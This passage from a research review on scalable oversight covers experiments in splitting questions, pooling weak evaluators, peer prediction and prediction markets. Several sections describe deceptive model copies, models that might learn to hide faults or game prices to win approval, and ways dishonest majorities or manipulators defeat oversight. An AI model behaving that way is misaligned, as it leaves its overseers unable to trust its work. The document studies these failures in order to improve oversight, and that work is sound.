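| Gives the claim, and a rival adds the context | 0.311 | −0.047 |
| Gives the claim and the context together | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Gives the claim first and the context later | 0.403 | 0.044 |

Paying at the end removes the profit from slicing, because the payments for all the messages add up to the total improvement from the first estimate to the last. This payment rule discourages a seller from hiding the context only if someone else is likely to reveal it, so the mechanism always allows another copy to speak. A fixed group could collude to raise its total reward, but a newcomer could profit by exposing the group.

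The paper proves that, in equilibrium, the first copy gives a message that no later copy can profitably add to, and the later copies give none. If the model has no other relevant information, this message is the claim and its context.

The evaluator can still end up with the wrong answer if the truth costs too much to defend. Suppose the company plans to release the billing change, and a short report of the double charge would rightly persuade it not to. An easy but false reply, that the bank rejects duplicates, would reverse that decision. Only a full simulation of the bank's system would show that the reply is wrong, and the simulation costs 100, while the right decision is worth 1. No copy will pay for the simulation, so the first copy expects the false reply to succeed and never reports the double charge.

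Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an abstract version of this case and hope to prove that the loss never exceeds the cost of defending the right information. That guarantee wouldn't help the company here, since the defence costs 100 and the company can lose at most 1. A stronger model's work could contain many such faults, each of which takes a sentence to report or deny but weeks to establish.

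## Experiments on splitting questions, with people and with language models

A question tree works only if someone can find sub-questions that weak overseers can answer and whose answers together settle the original question. The theory mostly assumes a good split is available, so only experiments can show whether people or models can find one.

Experiments on splitting questions can test capability, meaning whether many limited workers produce better answers than one worker alone, or oversight, meaning whether people who can't check a whole piece of work catch more of its faults when they get it in parts. A tree of models that writes excellent billing code might still not help a reviewer find a bug that charges customers twice.

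### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers write programs in relay. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then left notes and code for another player who was new to the problem. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematics and programming, and would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes.

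The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many problems received about as much time as one person would have needed. But the time was spread unevenly, and only 25 of the problems had more than five players. Nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans therefore conclude only that relay is probably less efficient than working alone for inexperienced players, who might have improved with practice.

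The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code. Nobody corrected the line because ten minutes was too short to understand both the problem and the program. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder to hand over because it often required understanding the whole problem. This is discouraging for oversight, which consists largely of finding mistakes.

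A relay only roughly imitates a tree, however. Each player took over the whole problem and had to decide what to do with it, while a reviewer at the bottom of a tree gets one small question. In 2019 Ought moved on to splitting questions into trees, using software called Mosaic that showed each person a single sub-question.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next published trial was closer to oversight. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An Ought employee read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The employee then argued for the claim with sub-claims and short quotes, and a second employee picked quotes that undermined each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step, such as a sub-claim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was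 to hold. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgements. The first two rows of the table include two further claims.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step each of a case with sub-claims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

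These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the data. With two other ways of combining the judgements, the accuracy in the last row falls to 59% or 55%, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The small gap between the last two rows is not evidence that deeper trees work better, because the deeper version used 1,552 judgements, compared with 344 for the shallower one, and some of its judges saw more text.

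The judges' mistakes are more informative than the averages. Under one pass mark, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. No sub-claim connected the excitement to the politics, and the rebuttal couldn't point this out because it could contain only quotes from the review.

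Ruth missed the double charge in much the same way, because the reports she received were all true but incomplete. Ought suggested letting the opponent make claims as well as quote, so that it could say, for example, "nothing here shows that the reviewer cared about the politics", but had not yet tried this. Ought's staff also made the test easier for the method by writing the claims themselves and choosing ones that suited a small tree.

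### Splitting a program for the person who repairs it

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, had GPT-4 write programs for competition problems and then split each one into smaller functions, with a description of what each function was for. The split program had to give the same outputs as the original on the test cases, so any mistakes in the original remained. To show GPT-4 which splits help, the researchers gave it examples from earlier repair sessions, along with programmers' comments on what had helped or hindered them.

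Thirty programmers, 11 of them experts, then spent 177 hours repairing programs for 30 problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve. Non-experts fully repaired 30% of the original programs and 63% of the split ones. Experts repaired 57% and 90%, so non-experts working on split programs did slightly better than experts working on the originals. Splitting also cut the time non-experts needed to reach the same partial score from 40 minutes to 12. Nearly all the benefit came on hard problems.

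Before using the splits, people could not reliably tell which of two would make repair easier. They were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while GPT-4 was right 78% of the time after seeing examples of real repairs. This is a good reason to let models propose the splits, but it is also worrying, because people given an unhelpful split might not realise it until they had wasted time on it.

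This is the strongest result with human participants in favor of splitting questions, but the participants only had to fix programs. Every program in the test was faulty, so they never had to decide whether anything was wrong. A reviewer of the billing change has to decide that first. GPT-4 also had no incentive to hide its mistakes, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the kind of subtle errors people tend to overlook.

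### The argument from company life

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought the relay result was predictable. In a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions, he argued that people are bad at splitting up intellectual work and that anyone who has spent time in a company of more than a dozen people knows it. A relay participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that eventually one player would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

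Most of Wentworth's evidence comes from business. He expects an owner who knows what a contract should achieve but knows no law, working with a lawyer who doesn't know the business, to write a worse contract than an owner who knows both. He had seen the same problem with product designers who couldn't code. Companies would profit greatly from a general solution, yet after centuries of trying they still don't have one. An engineer who agreed with him said from experience that the best fix for a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, which nobody finds unless one person understands both lasers and algorithms.

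Wentworth's second objection applies even if every helper means well. Helpers pass the answers that convince them up the tree, so the most persuasive answers are the most likely to reach the top, whether or not they are true. A larger tree produces more candidate answers, so the one that reaches the top may be very persuasive.

Rohin Shah replied that he had predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played. He had guessed that one hard problem would take the players more than fifty times as long as it would take him. He was still more hopeful about trees of models, for three reasons:

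- Copies of one model would have less reason to engage in office politics than employees with different ambitions.
- Designers could work out an elaborate protocol once and give it to every copy, while a company has to train each employee separately.
- A tree could be far larger than any company. After 100 rounds of iterated amplification with two sub-questions each, the model would be approximating 2^100 workers.

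Wentworth accepted the second reason, but said that if so much depended on the protocol, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people now. The third reason did not persuade him, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that in economic theory, most of the waste in organisations comes from people wanting different things. Dai asked why a tree would still have a company's problems if all the workers wanted the same thing and their labour was free. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who did share a goal, and they had plenty of trouble coordinating. Part of the difficulty is that people don't know how much their requests burden others.

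A commenter illustrated this with a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another, but spent hours each week negotiating rules about what was safe. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, and most of the negotiation stopped. If prices can help people who already trust one another, they may also help inside a tree, for example in deciding which sub-questions deserve an expensive expert.

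Christiano and colleagues had already argued that ten copies of a model don't have to work together efficiently, as long as they do slightly better than one copy, and that they can take turns instead of working at the same time. This is a fair answer to the complaint that splitting wastes effort, but it doesn't help with the faults that worry an overseer most, because extra labour is no use if nobody thinks to ask about the bank's late reply. Identical copies may even make this worse, because the similarity that helps them avoid conflict also makes them likely to miss the same questions.

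The experiments with people therefore weaken Wentworth's argument but don't refute it. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study clearly benefited from a split, which he might not have expected. But a model had made that split after seeing evidence of what helps, and the programmers already had the answer in front of them as a nearly working program.

### The first experiments with models

Wentworth also complained that the successful experiments used tasks that are easy to split, with the split written in advance. That describes the two best-known early experiments with models fairly well.

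The first experiment was the 2018 test of iterated amplification on five puzzles. In one, the model received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to find where a given item would be after up to 63 shuffles. Finding where 40 shuffles take an item, for example, can be split into finding where 20 take it and then where 20 more take it from there. A short program wrote these sub-questions in place of a person. The model received guaranteed correct answers only to the most basic questions, such as where a single shuffle takes an item.

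The model trained with amplification learned all five puzzles. Christiano and colleagues compared it with a model trained on the correct answers to the full questions. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question and, at worst, modestly more training steps, but it needed far less outside help. The program that split questions had to respond between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

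If the same held for real work, teaching a model how an expert divides a problem would take much less effort than having the expert solve millions of problems. But each puzzle had a known rule for splitting it, and Christiano and colleagues say their results do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

OpenAI's next experiment used real text and feedback from people. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise novels far too long for it to read at once. A program cut each book into passages. GPT-3 summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People trained it by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. At every level they saw only the text the model had been given, so they never had to read the book. Having them read whole books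 would have cost more than 50 times as much per piece of feedback.

To test the model, the researchers paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020, write a summary and rate the model's summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and about another 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average they were much better than the model's.

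Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree, because mistakes from lower levels had accumulated. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A person checking the next level up would see a proposal in the summary of that passage and have no reason to object.

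The summaries also lost information without any single mistake. If an author builds up resentment between two characters through dozens of small details, each may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, and the final summary then leaves out the theme. In the same way, a code review could miss a weakness spread over 64 modules. Feedback from higher up the tree did not seem to help either. A model trained only on the opening part of each book's tree did about as well as one trained on the whole tree.

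Unlike most later work, this experiment tested oversight, because people who had not read the books supervised the model and people who had read them checked the outcome. It showed that splitting can save a lot of labour. But the supervisors could have written better summaries than the model if they had taken the time to read the books, so the model was not stronger than its overseers in the sense that matters most.

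### Models that choose their own splits

More recent systems let the model decide how to divide the work. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text in a programming environment outside the model. The model writes code to search the text, cut out pieces, send each piece to another model call, and combine the results. Those calls can make further calls.

A related design is closer to the simplest form of HCH. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a model that can pause mid-reasoning and call a copy of itself. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) specifies that the copy sees only its own sub-problem and returns only its answer to the caller, which matters for oversight.

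Zhang and colleagues tested their system on GPT-5, then a leading model, and on Qwen3-Coder, an open model. In the GPT-5 tests, the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls. The table gives scores out of 100 on two of their tasks.

| | Model alone | With code, no sub-calls | One level of sub-calls | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs, GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
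| Comparing pairs, Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Questions about code, GPT-5 | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions about code, Qwen3-Coder | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

The first task requires the model to consider nearly every pair of entries in a long list, much as the company might check all 2,016 pairs of modules. Here GPT-5 improved with every level, although the task had only 20 questions. A model that writes code can loop over all the pairs without guessing which ones matter, so checking every pair of modules for faults between them looks more practical than it would with human reviewers.

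On questions about large collections of code, most of the improvement came from letting the model search the files. Sub-calls added little for GPT-5 and made Qwen3-Coder worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline at greater depths to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder made these often, and extra levels of recursion carried them into the sub-calls.

They also tried GPT-5.2 on long problems whose parts depend on one another. Its score rose from 38.7% alone to 50.6% with the recursive system, and to 65.6% when the researchers added hints about how to split the problems. In mathematics, it scored 26% alone, 5.6% with the recursive system, and 32% with the system and hints. At least for that model, choosing how to split a problem was still a large part of the difficulty, and a bad split gave worse results than not splitting at all. Models released since then may choose better.

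The million-step Towers of Hanoi run avoided this difficulty. Splitting the puzzle into single moves let models solve it with 20 disks, up from the five or six that leading models could reliably manage alone. But Meyerson and colleagues assumed that the steps were already defined, and left open how a system could discover good steps by itself. The run is good evidence that models can carry out a very long plan accurately once they have one.

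All three results are gains in capability. The researchers scored the system against known answers, and no weaker overseer had to decide whether to believe it. In the GPT-5 experiments, the stronger model chose the split and combined the answers while the weaker one did the small jobs, which is the reverse of oversight. A company could use the same software to check code, but a higher score on long documents doesn't measure how often the system would approve a change that charges customers twice.

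### Weaker judges and a stronger model's parts

Wen and colleagues ran one test of this kind, in which GPT-3.5 judged whether GPT-4's programs were correct, first in their original form and then split into parts. On one set of 120 competition problems, splitting raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 6.1% to 22.4%. When GPT-4 judged its own programs, accuracy rose from 10.2% to 42.9%. GPT-3.5 with splitting therefore did better than GPT-4 without it, though GPT-4 gained more from splitting.

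These accuracies are surprisingly low for a yes-or-no question. GPT-4 had solved only 18% of the problems, so a judge that called every program wrong would have been right 82% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the figures count only the 98 faulty programs, since 6 out of 98 is 6.1% and 22 out of 98 is 22.4%. If so, GPT-3.5 still missed 76 faulty programs with the help of splits. The figures would also leave out how often it rejected correct programs, so a judge that rejected more programs, correct or not, would also have scored higher.

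The test is still encouraging. As in the supervision problem, a weaker model judged a stronger one's work, and seeing the work in parts appears to have helped. But the test put no pressure on the stronger model to mislead. GPT-4 made the splits from examples of what people find helpful, and nobody rewarded it for getting faulty programs approved.

Mai and colleagues propose that a strong planner should split tasks for a judge of roughly human ability, and they suggest a fuller test. Non-experts would give feedback on the parts of a task that normally needs an expert, so that researchers could measure whether good parts produce a good overall result. This set-up is called sandwiching because the overseers know less than the model and the experts who grade the outcome know more. Some of the planners should also be rewarded for getting a faulty change past the non-experts, since that is the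 case that worries the company.

Such a test would have to check effort as well as honesty, since using models throughout a tree relies on the assumption that every copy does its best. In the billing tree, a copy can report "no faults found" whether it skimmed its two modules or read them closely. The company could plant known faults in a few modules and see which copies find them, provided the copies can't distinguish the planted faults from real ones.

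## Experiments on pooling weak evaluators, with people and with language models

In several designs, forecasters predict a judge's verdict on every case, but the judge checks only a random sample. A 2019 experiment on Foretold, an online prediction platform, tried this with people. Forecasters predicted what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the accuracy of books and papers, would conclude about claims on the industrial revolution. One claim was that Britain's laws before industrialisation were more favourable to industry than those of continental Europe. Van Nostrand then investigated a random sample of the claims, and the forecasters did not know in advance which ones.

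Each forecast received a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, giving the right answer a probability of 70% scores about −0.5, and giving it 5% scores about −4. People from networks of forecasting enthusiasts scored about −0.5 when the organisers pooled their forecasts. Paid crowdworkers scored about −4, no better than the guesses Van Nostrand made before doing any research.

The organisers also compared how much uncertainty each group removed per unit of cost, giving more weight to the important questions. By this measure, the enthusiasts provided about 72% as much value as Van Nostrand, and the crowdworkers provided negative value. A company with these results should first pay its judge to work more hours. Forecasters become worthwhile once the judge can't work any more, as is usual when a model produces far more work than anyone can audit.

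The trial was small and exploratory. Van Nostrand saw some of the forecasters' comments before reaching a verdict, so the comments may have swayed the verdicts the forecasters were trying to predict. The organisers also found that writing good questions took a lot of work, and they suspected that the questions easiest to hand over to a crowd might not be the important ones.

### Betting on whether studies replicate

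Published experiments allow a larger test, because other researchers can repeat an experiment to check the result. Replications, like audits, are slow and expensive, so nobody can replicate everything. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers traded on whether 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences would replicate. Hanson's logarithmic market maker set the prices. If a final price of at least 0.5 counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 75 findings, or 73%. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 86% across the projects.

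Most of the markets' mistakes were findings that they expected to replicate but that did not. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) counts 31 findings that the markets expected to fail, of which 28 did, and 72 that they expected to succeed, of which only 47 did. The markets had priced 25 of the 53 failed findings at 0.5 or higher. If a company merged every code change priced that high, and its market made mistakes at the same rate, it would merge nearly half of the bad changes. It could set a stricter threshold, but to choose one it would have to know how far to trust the prices. In these markets the prices were too optimistic, averaging 0.63 when only 49% of the findings replicated.

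Traders in those projects could expect nearly all their bets to be settled. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, came closer to a market with random audits. They had 162 social scientists trade on 41 online experiments and told them that only 26 would be repeated: the twelve with the highest prices, the twelve with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the other 17. They multiplied the payoffs on the random two by 8.5, the inverse of the 2-in-17 chance of selection. The same correction would keep Ruth's expected profit constant when the company audits some changes more often than others.

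Ten of the twelve highest-priced studies replicated, compared with four of the twelve lowest-priced. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.505, below the 0.581 in the pooled markets, though with so few studies the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.71. These results are the best evidence so far that people trade sensibly when some of their bets will never resolve. But the conditions were very different from a 2% audit rate, because nearly two-thirds of the studies were repeated and no payoff had to be multiplied by fifty.

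Forecasters did worse on less familiar material. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, describe a project in which markets and surveys forecast the results of 22 tests of whether established theories held in a new setting. Both were right half the time, no better than guessing. In their own study, groups estimated, discussed and re-estimated whether claims from hurried pandemic research would replicate. Experienced groups classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%, not a significant difference. The same kind of discussion had worked better on older findings. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants were right about 21 of 25 claims, or 84%, though all 25 were tested by unusually thorough replications.

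A strong model's output probably resembles the pandemic preprints more than classic psychology experiments. The traders also had a useful clue in the older studies, because findings with weak statistical evidence failed more often. If a company trains a model to get good prices for its work, the model may learn to remove such clues without fixing the faults.

### Whether betting improves on a poll

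Before trading, participants in the four pooled projects filled in a survey giving a probability for each finding. The simple average of their answers was right 66% of the time and the market 73%, a difference of seven findings. Gordon (2019) also compared Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, so lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The markets scored 0.192 and the surveys 0.205. The difference was also small in Holzmeister and colleagues' study, with a correlation of 0.505 for prices and 0.476 for the survey.

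When a market and a survey disagreed about a finding, the market predicted failure and the survey predicted success in all but one case. That is encouraging for oversight, where approving faulty work is the more harmful mistake. But everyone answered the survey before trading, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think and seeing the prices, rather than from betting.

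To compare prediction markets and polls fairly, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one or the other in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), which used 261 geopolitical questions. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of a poll. The researchers then gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and corrected the averages for systematic under- or overconfidence. With these adjustments, polls in which people worked in teams were more accurate than the market.

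Much of the benefit of betting therefore seems to come from giving more influence to people who know more, and an organisation with good records of which reviewers have been right can do that without a market. If the company audits only 2% of changes, it will take a long time to build those records.

These results also provide little evidence about the case in which only Omar has found the double payment, because most people in a geopolitical tournament know a little about most questions. Even in a weighted poll, the other reviewers' answers could outweigh his report, unless he had an exceptional record or the reviewers could show one another what they had found.

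### A model that argues with its own copy

Experiments with language models can include far more trials, and the easiest kind to run pools copies of a single model. *From Competition to Coordination* tests a simplified form of Hubinger's market making on 16 models. One copy plays M, the market maker, and gives an answer, a reason and a probability. Another copy writes one sentence meant to move that probability as far as possible, and M answers again. They repeat this until M has given ten answers or its last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of one another. The table shows the average gain in accuracy from M's first answer to its last, in percentage points, for each family of models.

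| Test | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General knowledge | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Commonsense morality | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Results varied a lot around these averages. Qwen 8B, a mid-sized model, gained between 11 and 18 points on every test, while OpenAI's two open models each lost accuracy on four of the five tests. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test.

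The experiment leaves out most of what makes Hubinger's proposal a form of oversight. Nobody trained M to predict a judge or trained the trader to find persuasive arguments, and there was no separate judge. The same model played both M and the trader, so M never faced an arguer that knew more than it did. The prompt told the trader not to make up information, and no trial included a trader that tried to deceive. A comparison with M's first answer also cannot separate the effect of the objections from the effect of answering again. At most, the gains suggest that some models can correct themselves when a copy objects. They are little evidence of how well a weak judge would oversee a stronger model.

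### How often models are wrong together

The same research group then built a conventional betting market. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, $100 each to bet with. The copies took turns trading on which of two answers was true and kept their winnings from one question to the next. One copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time and the market of ten 67.6%, which is no real difference. Using 5, 20 or 40 copies did not help either.

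The copies mostly failed on the same questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, so by the formula for effective votes, ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent evaluators. Other experiments have measured the same thing for different groups of models:

| Evaluators | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one small model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Ten small models with the correlation found across four families | 0.40 | 2.2 |
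| Three models deciding how past events turned out | 0.53 to 0.69 | 1.4 |
| Three models making calls on shares | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The last row comes from *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which used Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, whereas three equally accurate but independent models would have reached 64.9%. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee different mistakes, at least when predicting something as noisy as the direction of a share price.

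Some of the error correlation comes from training. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Accuracy also rose, by ten points in the larger model, so a company would not want to skip this training to get more varied evaluators. Giving each copy a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy, but ten copies were still worth only about two independent evaluators.

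The third row comes from a task much closer to judging. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models the same news sources and had them decide, after the events were over, how 1,189 questions from a betting exchange should resolve. The best single model was right 82.42% of the time, a majority vote 82.93%, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence 83.43%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

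All three models made the same mistake on a question about whether the first budget bill of a certain kind to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. They each worked out from the sources that the cuts came to roughly $825 billion, but answered "no" because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law. Voting could not correct the mistake because all three gave the same answer.

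Disagreement can still help a company decide which answers its judge should check. When the three models agreed, they were right 88% of the time, and when they split two to one, the majority was right 58% of the time. But the models were unanimous in 114 of the majority's 203 mistakes, so a judge who checked only the split votes would miss more than half the errors. If the judge also checked the unanimous answers in which the models had low confidence, only about 12 errors would remain. That would mean checking 53% of the questions, far more than the few per cent that the company can have its judge check.

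Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and answer again. Accuracy was only 76.11%, with about 80 more questions wrong than under the simple majority vote. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models persuading the others, but nearly all of the gap existed before any discussion. On questions where all three models agreed from the start, they made 198 errors, compared with 114 in the run without discussion. After reading the others' reasoning, the models changed a right answer to a wrong one 45 times and a wrong answer to a right one 43 times, a net loss of two answers. Some other difference between the two runs must be responsible for the gap, so the experiment is poor evidence that discussion does harm.

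Begin and colleagues found that the value of discussion depended on how many participants were misleading the others. When one copy in ten was instructed to mislead, a debate among the copies was about six points more accurate than the market. When nine in ten were, the debate's accuracy fell to 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, while the market's stayed at about 60%. A market seems to limit the damage when most participants are dishonest, but it is still not very reliable.

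Adding human traders to a group of models may help more than adding more models. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten models' forecasts with prices on a prediction market and found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of a model's errors and the size of the market's. The table uses a different measure, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with these.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

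If evaluators agree too easily, paying them for agreement makes the problem worse. Peer prediction pays for something slightly different, which is how much one answer helps an observer predict another. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A small model, which can be called the predictor, first estimates how likely a second participant is to give the answer it actually gave. The predictor then reads the first participant's answer and estimates again. The first participant's score is

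ln P(second answer, given the first) − ln P(second answer)

Suppose Ruth and Omar have both reviewed the billing change, and Omar answers that some customers will pay twice. The predictor gives this answer a probability of 0.2 before reading Ruth's review and 0.5 afterwards, so Ruth's score is ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. If she had written a false reassurance that lowered the probability to 0.05, her score would have been −1.39. Calculating her score doesn't require anyone to know whether the code is sound. The predictor receives a logarithmic score for its own estimates, which gives it an incentive to report them honestly.

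Ruth's average score over many questions measures how much information her answer carries about Omar's, and she cannot add information by distorting what she knows. Qiu and colleagues use this to show that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score. The proof assumes that all participants and predictors start from the same beliefs. A second theorem relaxes this assumption and shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and predictors and their beliefs are drawn from the same population.

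Both theorems concern a single participant who lies while the others are honest, and other equilibria may give equally high scores. If every participant swapped "sound" and "faulty" and the predictor learned to expect the swap, their answers would carry the same information and earn the same scores.

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. They instructed some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then checked whether the scores could be used to tell them apart. For comparison, they had a model judge each answer directly. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, its ratings were worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the predictor, and it worked better as the size gap grew.

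Qiu and colleagues explain this surprising trend by analogy with a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone gains little from a witness, but one who can't has to rely on the witness. An honest witness then helps a great deal and a dishonest one does a lot of damage, so the difference between the two witnesses' scores grows.

The scores also worked as a training signal. After training an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, Qiu and colleagues trained it again to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

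This is the most direct evidence that a weak evaluator can help supervise a much stronger model, but it has serious limitations. A method that distinguishes honest answers from deceptive ones may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a predictor of 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion, so the larger predictors slightly favoured wrong answers. Direct judges improved with size, reaching 0.24 at 7 billion. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the scores within each field, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge.

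Single answers are hard to judge this way. The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models took part. That may be good enough to rank two models or train on thousands of answers, but a company could not use it to approve a single change to its billing code.

Dishonest majorities are a bigger concern. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones once two participants were deceptive. Results were better with a much smaller predictor, but mixed when three of the four were deceptive. This is worrying because copies make highly correlated errors, so if training teaches one copy to hide a certain kind of fault, it has probably taught them all. Most of the deception in these experiments came from instructions to deceive. Qiu and colleagues found a similar trend with a model that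 had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, but they tested only one such model.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Evaluators who know different things are less likely to share mistakes than copies of one model, but each can judge only a small part of the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial judgements. For each multiple-choice question, one option is chosen at random, and a specialist in its field judges whether it is correct. Usually the specialist can only say that it is wrong.

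A model that answers correctly always avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. With K options, a model that answers wrongly hits it by chance once in every K − 1 questions. If the model avoids the ruled-out option on a share q of the questions, its accuracy is therefore

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.95, this gives 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. The estimate is right on average but noisier than one based on known answers. At 85% accuracy, the company would need about 3.4 times as many questions for equal precision.

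On a set of medical exam questions, the average accuracy estimate from 300 ruled-out options was 92.7%, the same as the accuracy measured with all the correct answers. In a task that assigned financial reports to one of 16 industries, the estimate had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, which made it nearly useless for a small set of reports. The researchers also used the estimates to choose among automatically designed teams of AI agents, and the chosen teams outperformed standard hand-made designs on three tests.

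The researchers simulated the specialists by generating their answers from the known correct ones, so these answers were never wrong. Real specialists would sometimes be wrong or unsure, and their fields would overlap. The method also measures average accuracy over many questions, so the company cannot use it to identify which particular answers are wrong.

The paper suggests applying the method to debugging by asking each component's engineers whether a fault could be in their component. That works if the fault is inside one component, but with the early retry between modules 12 and 41, each module's engineer could honestly rule out their own module.

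## Experiments on manipulation and thin trading in markets

The researchers who bet on replications had little to gain from a false price. If a company releases every change whose price is high enough, somebody will have a lot to gain from one, such as the team that wants its work released, or the model itself if its training rewards high prices. Manipulating a market means trading to move the price and influence the decisions based on it, rather than to profit from being right.

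In the billing market, with the market maker's constant b at 100, Ruth paid 91.6 to raise the price from 0.5 to 0.8. If the claim's true chance is only 0.5, the contracts she bought are worth 69.3 on average, so a manipulator who makes the same trade expects to lose about 22. Raising the price to 0.95 instead would bring the expected loss to about 83. Anyone who gains more than this from the release has a reason to make the trade.

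A trader who knows that 0.5 is right can push the price back down and expects to earn the same 22. Each time a trader does this, the manipulator must lose another 22 to restore the false price. The company can also raise b to make manipulation more expensive. At b = 1,000, the push to 0.8 costs 223, but the sponsor's maximum loss rises from 69 to 693.

The manipulator's expected loss also depends on the audit rule. If the company audits 2% of changes and refunds all other bets, that loss falls from 22 to about 0.45. The larger stakes that restore Ruth's reward for honest trading also restore the manipulator's expected loss.

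### Small pushes on 817 markets

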